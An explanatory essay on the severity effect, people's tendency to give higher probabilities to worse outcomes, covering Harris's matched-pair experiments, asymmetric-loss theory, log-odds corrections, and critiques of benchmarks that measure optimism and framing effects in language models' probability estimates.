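# Eliciting probabilities that do not depend on how bad the outcome is

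## The severity effect and what it takes to remove it

The severity effect is a tendency to state a higher probability for an event when its consequences are worse, even though the evidence about its likelihood is the same. Adam Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, produced the effect with a picture of an orchard. Each cell in a large grid stood for an apple tree, grey for good fruit and yellow for bad, and people estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter, picking an apple at random, would take one from a yellow tree. Some people read that the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous fruit, and others that the fruit was merely sour. Both groups saw the same grids, but the people who had read about poison gave higher estimates.

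This causes trouble when someone uses the estimate to make a decision. The standard theory of choice multiplies how bad an outcome is by how likely it is, and so assumes that people can assess the two separately. Harris illustrates the theory with an umbrella: getting wet scores −100, carrying the umbrella scores −10 whatever the weather, and a 30% chance of rain makes carrying it the better choice (−10 against −30). If the chance of rain is really 8%, leaving the umbrella at home scores −8 and is the better choice. But someone who dreads getting wet, and therefore puts the chance at 12%, will carry it. Their dread is counted twice, once in the −100 and again in the inflated probability.

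A person's judged probability is how likely they believe an event to be, and their stated probability is the number or phrase they report. One common reason the two differ is that the forecaster has a stake, meaning something to gain or lose from the event itself or from what others do with the forecast, apart from any payment for accuracy. A resident of a flood plain who wants the council to pay for a levee has a stake in what the council is told about flood risk. The people looking at the orchard had no stake, so the severity effect can occur without one.

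Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days to which they give a 30% chance of rain. Checking calibration requires resolvable questions, meaning questions that a fixed rule will settle soon enough for someone to score the forecast. For anyone forecasting today, whether it will rain tomorrow is resolvable, but whether civilisation will collapse by 2200 is not.

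### Asymmetric loss

The leading explanation of the effect comes from the psychologist Elke Weber. In *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, Weber (1994) argued that people who have to give a single best estimate of something uncertain consider the consequences of each kind of mistake. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that there is "a slight chance" of skin cancer. If the patient takes this to mean too low a number, the result may be a missed diagnosis and death. If the patient takes it to mean too high a number, the result is a few unnecessary check-ups, and then relief. Because underestimating is the more harmful mistake, this is a case of asymmetric loss, and a patient who wants to avoid that mistake will shift their estimate upwards. Weber suggests that people start from a first guess and imagine other values around it, and that fear leads them to imagine more values above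 the guess than below.

The same effect can occur in estimates of other quantities. Weber's worked example is the price of a vintage Volvo, which a trusted mechanic puts at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. Weighting the two estimates by trust (0.7 and 0.3) gives $2,150. A buyer, who loses money by overestimating, lowers this by a quarter of the $500 gap between the estimates and arrives at a "true" price of $2,025, while a seller raises it by the same amount and arrives at $2,275. The figures are invented, but they illustrate a model that Birnbaum and Stegner fitted in 1979 to people's judgments of used-car prices. In that study, people gave lower prices when assigned the buyer's side than when assigned the seller's.

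A short calculation gives the size of the lean. Suppose the forecaster is unsure about the true frequency of an event, and write F(r) for the forecaster's probability that the true frequency is r or lower. The forecaster has to report one number, r. Each percentage point of underestimate costs a, and each point of overestimate costs b. Now raise the report slightly. If the truth lies above r, which has probability 1 − F(r), the rise saves a per point. If the truth lies below r, which has probability F(r), the rise costs b per point. Raising the report therefore pays until the expected saving and the expected cost are equal:

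a × (1 − F(r)) = b × F(r), which gives F(r) = a / (a + b).

The report that minimises expected loss is therefore the a/(a+b) quantile of the forecaster's probability distribution, the value with that share of the probability below it. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites textbooks from the 1960s for this result. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) extends it to a wider family of loss functions, where the relative penalties for the two errors still determine the level of the quantile.

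If a forecaster's uncertainty about an event's probability is spread evenly from 0 to 20%, and overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, the best report is the median, 10%. If each point of underestimate is four times as bad as a point of overestimate, the best report rises to 16%, the value with four fifths of the probability below it. With each point of overestimate counted as a loss of 1, moving the report from 10% to 16% reduces the expected loss from 12.5 to 8. The forecaster has learned nothing new about the event, and the average of their judged probability is still 10%.

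The formula depends only on the ratio of a to b, so a disaster that made both mistakes a thousand times worse would not change the reported probability. On this account, severity affects the report only by making one mistake worse than the other. Weber therefore predicts no effect when the two mistakes are equally bad, and a reversed effect when overestimates are worse. The published version of the orchard work, *Estimating the probability of negative events*, supports this account. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) found the higher estimates for events that somebody could still control, which fits because a wrong estimate does no harm in either direction if nobody can act on it.

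The width of the uncertainty matters as much as the losses from error. If the same forecaster had narrowed the range to 8–12%, a four-to-one loss ratio would have moved the report only to 11.2%. Severity effects should therefore be largest where there is the least evidence.

Asymmetric loss is a good guide to the direction of the severity effect but a poor guide to its size, which depends on details that nobody measures in survey respondents. If losses grow with the square of the error, a four-to-one loss ratio moves the report in the first example to 13.3% instead of 16%. Uneven uncertainty makes an even bigger difference. Suppose someone gives nine chances in ten to a frequency of 1% and one chance in ten to a frequency of 50%, so that the judged probability is 5.9%. Under the linear losses above, the loss-minimising report is 1% for every loss ratio below nine to one, and then jumps to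 50%. Even equal linear losses fail to elicit the judged probability here, because they call for the median and the judged probability is the mean. Equal squared losses do call for the mean.

Gneiting points out that forecasters are often asked only for their "best prediction", with no definition of best. Some give a mean, some a median, and some, who consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other, give a higher or lower quantile. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore give different numbers without either making a mistake. Gneiting's remedy, which applies well beyond severity, is to name the quantity wanted or disclose the scoring method beforehand.

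Some risk analysts deliberately overestimate risk. For offshore equipment, Norstrøm (1996), in *The Use of Precautionary Loss Functions in Risk Analysis*, proposed a loss function that grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero, so that no analyst can report zero risk. Applied to a pump's failure rate, it raised the estimate by 33%, from 51.7 to 68.7 failures per million hours, and the increase would shrink as failure records accumulated. More recently, *OmniCyRisk* (2026) trained a model to forecast the impact of tropical cyclones on individual counties. The training penalizes an underestimate five times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size (on a logarithmic scale), because forecasting too little impact is the worse error in practice. Both papers publish their weights, so a reader who wants an unslanted estimate knows what to correct for. When a person says 16%, a listener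 can't tell from the number alone whether they believe 16% or believe 10% and added a margin.

The severity effect may change what people believe or only what they report. Harris divides making an estimate into gathering evidence, forming an internal estimate and reporting it, and rules out the first stage as the source of the effect in the orchard case because the whole grid stayed in view. Of the other two, Harris favours the internal estimate, partly because of a bargaining experiment that Bottom and Paese published in 1999. Buyers and sellers negotiated over a used truck and privately wrote down their guesses at the other side's limit. The guesses were too hopeful even though the opponent never saw them, and when the real limits were revealed, some participants decided that their opponents were lying. This is suggestive, but guessing a limit on a truck's price is quite different from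 estimating the probability of a death, and Harris grants that the question is difficult to settle. The answer affects which designs can remove the effect. Paying for accuracy, for instance, gives people a reason to report what they believe, but it can't change the belief itself. Someone who has sincerely come to believe 16% will still report 16%, however good the incentive.

### Severe events are usually rarer

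Comparing the probabilities people give to mild and terrible real events does not isolate the severity effect, because severity and frequency are linked. The annual number of earthquakes falls roughly tenfold with each step up in magnitude, according to *How Often Do Earthquakes Occur?* (2025), a fact sheet from the seismology consortium IRIS. IRIS's *Frequently Answered Question* gives long-term averages of about 17 earthquakes a year between magnitude 7.0 and 7.9, and one of magnitude 8 or above. A forecaster who gives the bigger earthquake the lower probability is therefore right. The strength of the link also varies between hazards, which rules out a standard correction. Marani (2021) found in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* that the probability of an epidemic falls only slowly as its intensity rises, so extreme epidemics are relatively likely.

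The link can hide a severity effect. When people put a number on a phrase, they take into account how common the condition is (its base rate), and stomach trouble is far more common than skin cancer. Most people therefore read "a slight chance" of gastric disturbances as a higher number than "a slight chance" of skin cancer, as Weber reports, which looks like the opposite of a severity effect. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either condition gave skin cancer the higher number.

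Overestimates caused by an outcome's rarity can be mistaken for an effect of its severity. Radiographers in one data set overestimated the probability that a lesion was a malignant tumour, and weather forecasters have overestimated the probability of severe storms. Harris points out that these outcomes are rare as well as bad, and that people tend to overestimate low frequencies of any kind, so rarity alone could account for both findings.

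One way around the problem is to ask people what they think the base rate is and adjust for it statistically, though this corrects only for the factors researchers think to include. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, concluded that perceived severity and perceived base rate each shift the numbers people attach to probability phrases. They also found strong context effects that neither factor explained. Harris reads their studies as showing that severity raised the estimates for only some of the materials.

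A cleaner way is to vary severity while holding the base rate fixed. *Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) did this for phrases about environmental hazards, and the orchard grid does it by showing the frequency. People might still use outside knowledge when they judge the grid, but that should have made their estimates lower for lethal apples than for sour ones, since sour apples are much more common.

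### Three tests for a design

Anyone who proposes a method for removing the severity effect should be able to show that answers stay the same when only severity changes, that accuracy does not fall, and that people can use the method when no one will find out whether the event happened.

Testing whether severity changes people's probability estimates requires a matched pair of questions with the same evidence about likelihood but different consequences, such as the orchard with poisonous apples and the orchard with sour ones. The test is fair only if the change in severity carries no information about likelihood, which is hard to ensure outside the laboratory. People told that a bridge carries a school bus route instead of a farm track, for example, may reasonably suppose that engineers inspect it more often. Averages can also hide the effect. If greater severity raises the estimates of half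 a group and lowers those of the other half, the mean answer can be the same for both questions even though hardly anyone is free of the effect.

A design that drove everybody to answer 50% would remove the severity effect, and removing the effect does not remove other errors. Where fewer than 5% of the orchard's trees were yellow, even the people who had read about sour fruit gave an average estimate of about 13%. Estimates must therefore be accurate too, and the measure of accuracy needs to be chosen carefully because a less informed forecaster can score better on some measures. In a simulation by Gneiting, one forecaster knew exactly how a volatile asset price was generated and always forecast its true mean, while another forecast 0.05 every day. The second had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), but the first had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61).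 For yes-or-no events, the safe choice is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest when forecasters report their true judgment of the probability. Calibration is a useful check but a weak one by itself, since a forecaster can achieve it by quoting the long-run average every time, without distinguishing dangerous years from quiet ones.

Checking accuracy requires outcomes, and there are few for severe events. If one forecaster puts the yearly probability of a disaster at 1% and another puts it at 3%, their forecasts imply about a 90% and a 74% chance of ten years without it. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower figure by only 1.2 to 1. Some events will not resolve within anyone's career, and a few would leave nobody alive to score the forecasts. For those events, evidence of accuracy has to come from other questions, together with some reason to think that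 the accuracy carries over. The check for sameness is still possible because comparing a matched pair requires no outcome.

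## Matched pairs of severe and mild outcomes

In a matched pair, people are randomly assigned to answer either a severe or a mild version of a question, and the versions differ only in the consequences they describe. If the severe group gives higher probabilities, by more than chance would explain, then the described consequences caused the difference. Most of the careful experiments of this kind come from Harris and his collaborators, who found gaps of a few percentage points in some settings and none in others. It is still not entirely clear why the results differ between settings.

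### Building a pair

The hardest part is keeping the evidence about likelihood the same for both outcomes. In 1965 the psychologists Pruitt and Hoge showed people 24 flashes, each from one of two lights, and asked for the probability that the next flash would come from the first light. That flash would win or lose them up to 50 cents. People gave lower probabilities when the flash would cost them money, which looks like the reverse of a severity effect. But as Harris points out, they may reasonably have doubted that they would leave an experiment owing money to the experimenter, in which case the payoff was evidence about the next flash.

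The evidence should also be complete, but the exact probability should be hard to read from it. If a question states that the chance is 30%, people will repeat the figure. The orchard grid had 2,236 cells, too many to count in a few minutes, and Harris excluded anyone who took 15 minutes or more, in case they had counted them.

The two stories in a pair should differ only in the consequence, but the first orchard stories differed in other ways too. People in the poison group read that the farmer's daughter was always playing among the trees, that she often picked apples despite his warnings and that he was very worried. The sour-apple story had none of these details. The question was about a random pick, so the daughter's habits should not have affected the answers, but they may have influenced some readers. In a later version, both groups read about a contaminated pesticide and an anxious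 father, and the stories differed in little except whether the apples killed people or tasted horrible.

Each version goes to different people because anyone who sees both will notice that the evidence is identical and may give the same number twice to be consistent. This design requires large samples. In an experiment with coloured counters described below, the standard deviation of people's answers was about 24 percentage points and the gap between the groups was 8.5. With that much variation, a study needs about 130 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.5-point gap, and over 1,000 per version to detect a three-point gap. Asking each person for several estimates and averaging them removes some of the noise.

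After participants give their probabilities, the researchers should ask them how bad the outcome would be. If the severe group doesn't rate its outcome as worse than the mild group rates its own, equal probabilities aren't evidence that severity has no effect on the estimates.

The effect of severity is measured by comparing the two groups' estimates with each other rather than with the true probability. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) explain in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* that people misjudge probabilities for many reasons unrelated to consequences. For instance, black squares may catch the eye more than white ones, which would raise everyone's estimate of the proportion of black. An error shared by both groups cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

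### The orchard and the bomber

Harris's thesis contains seven experiments on bad outcomes. In the first, 100 people recruited online each judged three orchard grids, in which bad trees made up less than 5%, half, and more than 90% of the total. Among those who passed the basic checks, the 40 people in the poison group gave higher estimates at all three levels than the 33 in the sour group. Harris found the same thing in an exact repeat with 100 usable participants, and again in the version with the better-matched stories, which had new colours, new proportions (20%, 50% and 80%) and 227 participants. The gaps between the groups, calculated from the test statistics, were about 5, 3 and 3 percentage points in the three experiments. These effects are small, but the task took only two minutes and the farm was imaginary, so it is a little surprising to find any.

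The next two experiments found no effect of severity. In the first, a British bomber is low on fuel and has to release its bomb over a landscape with a river running through it. The bomb will be harmless in the river but will explode on the ground, which is a crowded city in one version and empty fields in the other. People looked at a map and judged the chance that the bomb would miss the river. The 61 participants with usable data gave much the same answers for the city as for the fields. Harris wondered whether the orchard's separate cells had encouraged people to think in terms of counts, and so laid a grid over the map and repeated the experiment with 110 people, but again found no effect.

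Harris's explanation is that the farmer could still protect his daughter from the apples by keeping her out of the orchard, and would be more likely to do so if he thought the risk was high. Nobody could do anything about the bomb, so asymmetric loss gave people no reason to overestimate or underestimate the probability.

To test this, Harris kept the poison in both versions and varied what the farmer could do. Some people read that he had already taken every feasible step. Others read that he wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of harming his daughter. Among 192 people, those who read about the fence gave estimates about three points higher overall, although the difference disappeared for the grid that was almost entirely poisonous. Those who read that nothing more could be done gave estimates statistically indistinguishable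 from those for sour apples in the earlier experiments. People were not randomly assigned between these separate experiments, but the grids and the website were the same. This result is the best evidence in the thesis that the severity of an outcome does not by itself raise estimates. It also counts against fear as the explanation, since people usually feel more fear when they have less control.

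The seventh experiment varied both severity and control. Debris from Royal Air Force training flights might fall on a densely populated town or on uninhabited wasteland. In one condition the air force was considering the site and asked for an estimate, and in the other it had no alternative site and did not ask. Harris predicted a severity effect only where the air force still had a choice, and separate tests on the 205 participants found one there and none in the other condition. But those separate results do not establish that the severity effect differed between the conditions, and the direct test of that difference, the interaction between severity and control, was not significant. Harris also tested the predicted pattern of four averages, one high and three low, and the data fitted it well. That test is not very demanding, because on the reported figures the data would also have fitted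 if severity had had just as large an effect when the air force had no choice, provided that control also raised everyone's estimates.

The journal paper by Harris and colleagues reports five of the seven experiments. It omits the two bomber studies, whose null results prompted the idea about control. Those null results are less firm than they look, because the first bomber study, with 61 people, could not have ruled out a gap of three points, the size of the typical orchard effect.

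"Control" here means that someone will make a decision that depends on the estimate, even if they can't affect the event itself. Nobody can stop the rain, but a forecast of rain affects who carries an umbrella. This definition raises a problem for users of forecasts, because people usually commission a forecast of a disaster to decide what to do about it, and Harris's account predicts inflated numbers in that situation.

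In each of the five experiments that found an effect, a character in the story had asked for the estimate. Harris raises the possibility that people were instead trying to persuade that character, for example by giving the farmer a high number so that he would build the fence. This would still be a response to asymmetric loss, but it would affect only the probability people stated, not the one they judged to be true. An experimenter could separate the two by having people make a private estimate before a decision that depends on it, with no chance to pass the estimate on.

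### Pleasant outcomes

If consequences in themselves distorted how likely people think an outcome is, very good outcomes might have this effect as well as very bad ones. Harris tested this in four experiments with the same kind of grid. Earlier work by Bar-Hillel and Budescu had used cash prizes and found almost no wishful thinking, but Harris suspected that cash was too dull to provoke an emotional response.

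In the first experiment, an employee of the year at Rolex picked a box at random from a storeroom, and the winning boxes held either a diamond-encrusted watch worth £9,820 or a paperweight worth £9.99. In the second, scientists searched one site in the Amazon rainforest for a plant that might cure either cancer or cold sores. The third repeated the second with people recruited in a different way. For the fourth, Harris brought 100 psychology students into the laboratory and sat them in front of a sweet tin full of bird seed, with 120 drinking straws stuck in it. Half of them would win a Mars bar, which lay in plain view, if they drew a straw with a black end. (All of them did, because 114 of the straws were black.)

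None of the four experiments found an effect. Harris pooled the first three and found that the data fitted "no difference" better than "some difference" by 4.6 to 1 for grids with few winning cells, 3.1 to 1 for grids with half and 7.7 to 1 for grids with nearly all. This is moderate support for there being no effect. For grids with few winning cells, where wishful thinking might seem most natural, people gave slightly lower estimates for the better prize.

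The implications of the null results for asymmetric loss are less clear. Harris argues that good outcomes cannot produce it, because failing to get something good is not a loss. Weber disagrees and seems to be right, since a low estimate would do a great deal of harm if it led a research team to abandon an expedition and the cure was there. But nobody in the four experiments had a decision to make, so both views predict the null results. Harris suggests an experiment that would help, in which the leader of the rainforest team asks for an estimate before deciding whether to go.

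### Dice, chemicals and a £5 note

The 2017 paper was mainly about a different bias, the supposed tendency to think that bad things happen to other people. To test for it, Harris and colleagues varied both who would suffer and how severe the outcome was, which made Studies 3, 4 and 5 three more matched-pair experiments.

Study 3 recruited 389 people in the United States, each of whom answered two questions. In the severe version of the first, you find $100 in the street, and a rich, rude stranger who was also reaching for it proposes a game. You will roll a die four times, and if two or more sixes come up, the stranger gets the money. In the mild version, a companion asks you to roll a die four times, and nothing depends on the result. In the second question, a container will fall at random somewhere on a map of underground watercourses. In the severe version, it holds chemicals that would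 poison a city's drinking water and kill thousands. In the mild version, it holds harmless organic material that would very slightly change the water's taste. For some people the money and the city were their own, and for others they belonged to someone else.

Participants rated the severe outcomes as worse than the mild ones, with average badness on a seven-point scale of 4.65 against 1.25 for the dice and 6.57 against 3.07 for the container. They also gave the severe outcomes higher probabilities. The data were 13 times more likely under a model with a severity effect than under a model without one, and the test statistic and the spread of answers imply a gap of roughly four to five percentage points. Whose money or city was affected made no detectable difference.

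Unlike most questions about disasters, the dice question has an exact answer. The probability of at least two sixes in four rolls is one minus the probability of none and the probability of exactly one:

1 − (5/6)⁴ − 4 × (1/6) × (5/6)³ = 171/1296, or 13.2%.

The average estimate was 22.9%. People were already too high, and severity pushed them further from the truth.

In Study 4 the money was real. An experimenter approached 200 people at University College London and described a bag holding six counters, one of them red. A player would draw a counter four times, putting it back each time. In the severe condition, some people held a £5 note, which they would have to hand back if red came up at least once, while others only read about a player who might lose £5. In the mild condition nobody mentioned money. The average estimate of the chance of drawing red at least once was 45.7% in the severe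 condition and 37.2% in the mild one. The correct answer is

1 − (5/6)⁴ = 671/1296, or 51.8%.

This time the severe group was more accurate, with an error of 6 points compared with 15 for the mild group. Both groups underestimated how quickly chances add up over repeated draws, and severity happened to raise estimates, which offset part of that error. Removing the severity effect here would have made the average forecast less accurate.

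In both studies, the threat of losing money raised the estimate, but seeing this requires comparing the severe group with the mild group. Comparing only the severe groups with the truth would suggest that the threat makes people pessimistic about dice and optimistic about counters.

In Study 4, accuracy improved for the average answer but hardly at all for individual answers. People differed so much that the root-mean-square error of individual answers was about 26 points in the severe condition and 27 in the mild one. A decision maker would notice the difference when averaging many forecasts, but not when relying on a single adviser.

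In Study 4, many participants started to hand the £5 back even after winning and were surprised to learn that they could keep it, so the threatened loss may never have felt real to them. For Study 5, the experimenters hid the note in an envelope with a signed letter stating that the money now belonged to the participant unless they lost it in the game. They recruited 240 people and kept the 189 who answered every question about the set-up correctly. This time severity had no overall effect. The only significant result was that the effect of severity depended on whose money was at stake, with people facing a loss of their own giving higher estimates than people judging someone else's.

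It is strange that the effect vanished in Study 5, where the money was more believable. Harris and colleagues have no explanation and attribute the difference between the studies to chance, which is reasonable because a combined analysis found no significant difference between them. If answers varied about as much in Study 5 as in Study 4, the gap in Study 5 was less than four points in either direction, and the average gap across the two studies is between 2.5 and 6 points. That range is a better estimate of the effect than the 8.5 points from Study 4 alone.

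### What drives the effect

The later experiments fit badly with the idea that severity matters only when somebody has a decision to make. The container was as far beyond anyone's control as the bomb, and the players in Study 4 could not refuse to draw, yet both studies found a severity effect. Perhaps people assume without being told that a warning might do some good, as Harris supposes they did in the first orchard experiments. But the account becomes hard to test if we can assume implicit control whenever an effect appears and no control whenever it doesn't. Alternatively, the effect in Study 4 may have been partly due to chance, as the null result in Study 5 suggests, or something besides asymmetric loss may be involved.

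One possible explanation is arousal. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argued that people become aroused when much is at stake and mistake this feeling for a sense that the event is likely. Bad and good outcomes would then both seem more probable than neutral ones, whether or not anyone could act. This would explain the results with the container and the counters, but not why Harris found no effect of diamond watches or cures for cancer. De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce the earlier results, and their combined analysis favoured no effect.

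De Moliere's (2015) doctoral thesis, *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates*, reports four failed replications that probably overlap with those in the joint paper. De Moliere also measured arousal directly, through skin conductance, and found no sign that it drove the effect. Four further experiments gave more support to control as an explanation. Powerful people, who tend to feel more in control of events, gave higher probabilities to negative outcomes, while powerless people did not. When De Moliere varied how controllable the event was, the results again favoured asymmetric loss.

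Asymmetric loss therefore has the best support of the explanations so far, though that support is less consistent than the orchard alone suggests. The effect itself looks better supported than any explanation of it. *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola* (2025) found, in two preregistered experiments with 1,318 people, more than in any of the studies above, that people judged a severe outcome more probable than a mild one whichever way the researchers wrote the ratio. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* also found the effect among professional weather forecasters in Southeast Asia, so it is not confined to online volunteers.

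### Turning a gap into a correction

Once a matched pair has shown how much severity raises people's answers, other forecasts can be adjusted for it. The adjustment is usually made in log-odds, because subtracting percentage points can give impossible results. Subtracting Study 4's 8.5 points from a forecast of 5%, for example, gives a negative probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so no adjustment to them can produce a probability below 0% or above 100%.

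For Study 4, the calculation is:

- severe group: ln(0.457/0.543) = −0.17
- mild group: ln(0.372/0.628) = −0.52
- gap: 0.35

Subtracting 0.35 from a forecaster's log-odds divides their odds by 1.42. If a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, the odds are 0.111. Dividing by 1.42 gives odds of 0.078, or a corrected probability of about 7%. A forecast of 50% would become 41%, and a forecast of 1% would become 0.7%.

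The corrected figure is easy to calculate but doubtful, because the size of the gap is uncertain. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval for Study 4 of roughly 0.07 to 0.63 in log-odds, so the corrected figure for a stated 10% could be between 5.6% and 9.4%. If the average of Studies 4 and 5 is a better guide, the gap is about half as large and the corrected figure is about 8.5%.

The correction also assumes that severity shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every level of probability. Study 4 cannot test this, because everyone in it judged the same game. The orchard experiments used several levels, and the gap in percentage points did not vary significantly between them. But the same gap in points is a larger shift in log-odds at low probabilities than near 50%. A rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the log-odds, while a rise from 13% to 16% adds 0.24. If severity adds a fixed number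 of points, a stated 10% should be corrected by subtracting the full 8.5 points, which leaves 1.5%. If severity multiplies the probability by a fixed factor, the corrected figure is 8.1%. The experiments are too small to show which of these rules is right, and the choice matters most for low probabilities, where most forecasts of disaster lie.

Study 4 used a £5 note and a bag of six counters, so it is also far removed from forecasting a catastrophe. The draw leaves much less room for doubt than a question about a pandemic, and no policy depends on it. If asymmetric loss is the cause, both differences suggest that the effect is larger for real disasters than in Study 4, but the data don't show how much larger. Professional forecasters might also show a larger or smaller effect than passers-by on a London campus.

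The average gap also may not match any one person's gap. If half of a group adds a large safety margin and the other half adds none, a correction based on the average is too small for the first half and adds an error to the second half's estimates. Forecasters who know their numbers will be corrected can also raise them to compensate.

Even a perfect correction for severity would not guarantee a better forecast. It would help with the dice, where the other errors were in the same direction as the error from severity, but not with the counters. For an event with no known probability, nobody can tell which case applies.

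Matched pairs are therefore better at detecting the severity effect than at removing it. Dividing people into two groups doesn't change how either group thinks, so the people who answer the severe question still give inflated numbers. In some cases an analyst can avoid the problem by asking only the mild question. If the same type of valve protects both a car park and a hospital basement from flooding, engineers can estimate how often it fails without knowing which building lies below, and the estimate applies to both. But this works only when the likelihood is unrelated to the consequences, and for the largest disasters the two are usually related. The features that would let a virus kill a tenth of humanity, such as how easily it spreads and how often it kills, are also part of the evidence about how likely such a virus is to appear. A question about a milder virus would be about a different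 event, with a different probability.

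## Paired questions put to language models

Researchers now ask language models to forecast events, including disasters. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an average estimate of 10.2% from 241 models at their default settings. Estimates from newer models varied less, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for older models. Models trained on much the same human writing could all have picked up the same severity effect, so their agreement doesn't show that the figure is free of one.

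Paired designs suit language models well. Experiments with people have to give each version of a question to a different group, but a model can answer both, each in a fresh session with no memory of the other. Any gap between the answers then can't come from differences between forecasters. Repeating the questions many times averages out random variation, but a hundred answers about one dam measure the gap precisely only for that dam. A general conclusion needs many different scenarios.

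### Success and failure

The largest study of this kind, *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), pairs success with failure instead of a severe outcome with a mild one. Its 60 short scenarios cover everyday matters such as exams, shops and exercise routines. In one, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes and, in a separate session, the probability that the student doesn't. Sixteen models from eight providers answered each question five to ten times.

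For each scenario, the score is

P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive average scores, and GLM-4.7-flash had the highest, at +16.6. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages. On 15 further items that stated the base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model had a deviation of zero.

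The trouble is that the score does not measure optimism. Removing the brackets gives

P(success) + P(failure) − 100,

which is only the amount by which the two answers miss 100. Suppose the right answers are 60% for success and 40% for failure. A model that moves ten points from failure to success answers 70% and 30%, which is plainly optimistic, and it scores zero. A model that moves ten points the other way also scores zero.

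The researchers did not recode the failure answers before applying the formula; doing so would have changed what the formula means. In their worked example, GPT-5.4 gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The score is 72 − (100 − 20) = −8, which they label pessimistic, even though the model gave failure a lower probability than the 28% implied by its answer about success.

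The problem lies in the design as well as the formula. Let p be the correct probability of success, and suppose the model's answer is too high by u on the success question and by v on the failure question. The score is u + v. An optimistic model has a positive u and a negative v, so its errors partly or wholly cancel. The difference u − v would reveal optimism, but calculating it from the answers requires p, which nobody knows for an invented student. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, used the same formula to compare the numbers that models attach to opposite words such as "likely" and "unlikely". They state that the formula does not show which number in the pair is off, or in which direction.

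Models can still be compared with each other, because p is the same for all of them. The failure answer implies a probability of success (100 minus the answer), and averaging this with the success answer gives a midpoint. A more optimistic model should have a higher midpoint. Cho and Koshiyama give the average answers of six models in a five-run pilot, from which the midpoints follow:

| Model | Success answer | Failure answer | Score | Midpoint for success |
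|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The models' scores span 21 points, but their midpoints span only five and put the models in a different order. Gemini Pro 3.1 is optimistic by its score but has the lowest midpoint of the six, below that of Claude Sonnet, which is pessimistic by its score. The midpoints are rough because the researchers dropped answers of exactly 50, so the averages may cover slightly different scenarios for different models. Still, they give little support for dividing the models into optimists and pessimists. Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise this, attributing GPT-5.4-mini's score to inflation of both answers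 "rather than directional optimism".

A pilot with ten scenarios shows that the labels can mislead. The researchers applied the same formula to how strongly a model recommends acting and not acting, each rated from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). Llama 3.3 scored −69.6, which they read as caution. But that score means the two ratings added up to about 30, so on average the model advised against both acting and not acting.

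The benchmark does show that most of these models give too much probability, on average, to whichever outcome the question names. This matters for disaster forecasts because people usually ask for the chance that the disaster happens, not the chance that it doesn't. If a model's answers to those two questions add up to 113% and the excess is split evenly, its answer to the first is 6.5 percentage points too high because the question named the disaster. Averaging the first answer with 100% minus the second removes this error, but not any effect of optimism, pessimism or severity.

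The zero deviation on items with a stated base rate is weak evidence of how well a model estimates probabilities, because the model can copy 25% from the text for one question and subtract it from 100% to get 75% for the other.

Training also affects the sums. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after chat training. Training lowered the score in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. They conclude that chat training sets the direction of a model's bias, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that it changes whether the model's answers add up to more or less than 100.

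In another test, a paragraph added to GPT-5.4's instructions warned that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked the model to correct for this. The average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which the paper describes as absorbing about a third of the model's score of +10.0. But the average estimate and the score are different quantities. If only the success answers fell by 3.6 points (the unrounded change), the score would fall by 3.6. If both sets of answers fell by that much, it would fall by 7.2. If the model did exactly what the warning asked, lowering its success answers and raising its failure answers equally, the score would not change.

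### Restating the probability

In other experiments, researchers tell the model the probability and vary only how the prompt expresses it. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about consequential decisions, such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. One version of a scenario might give a 60% chance of a favourable outcome (the gain frame) and the other a 40% chance of not achieving it (the loss frame). Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain to the proposed action and rated its risk from 1 to 5.

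The recommendation differed between the frames in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were into or out of "uncertain", and the recommendation switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases. The loss frame also raised the risk rating by an average of 0.29 points. Random variation can't explain much of this. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational wording, answers disagreed 34% of the time across versions, compared with 7% when the same version was repeated.

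The follow-up also compared two remedies. Stating both probabilities in one standard form in the prompt cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation, and eliminated the difference in risk ratings. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them cut the rate only to 22.8%.

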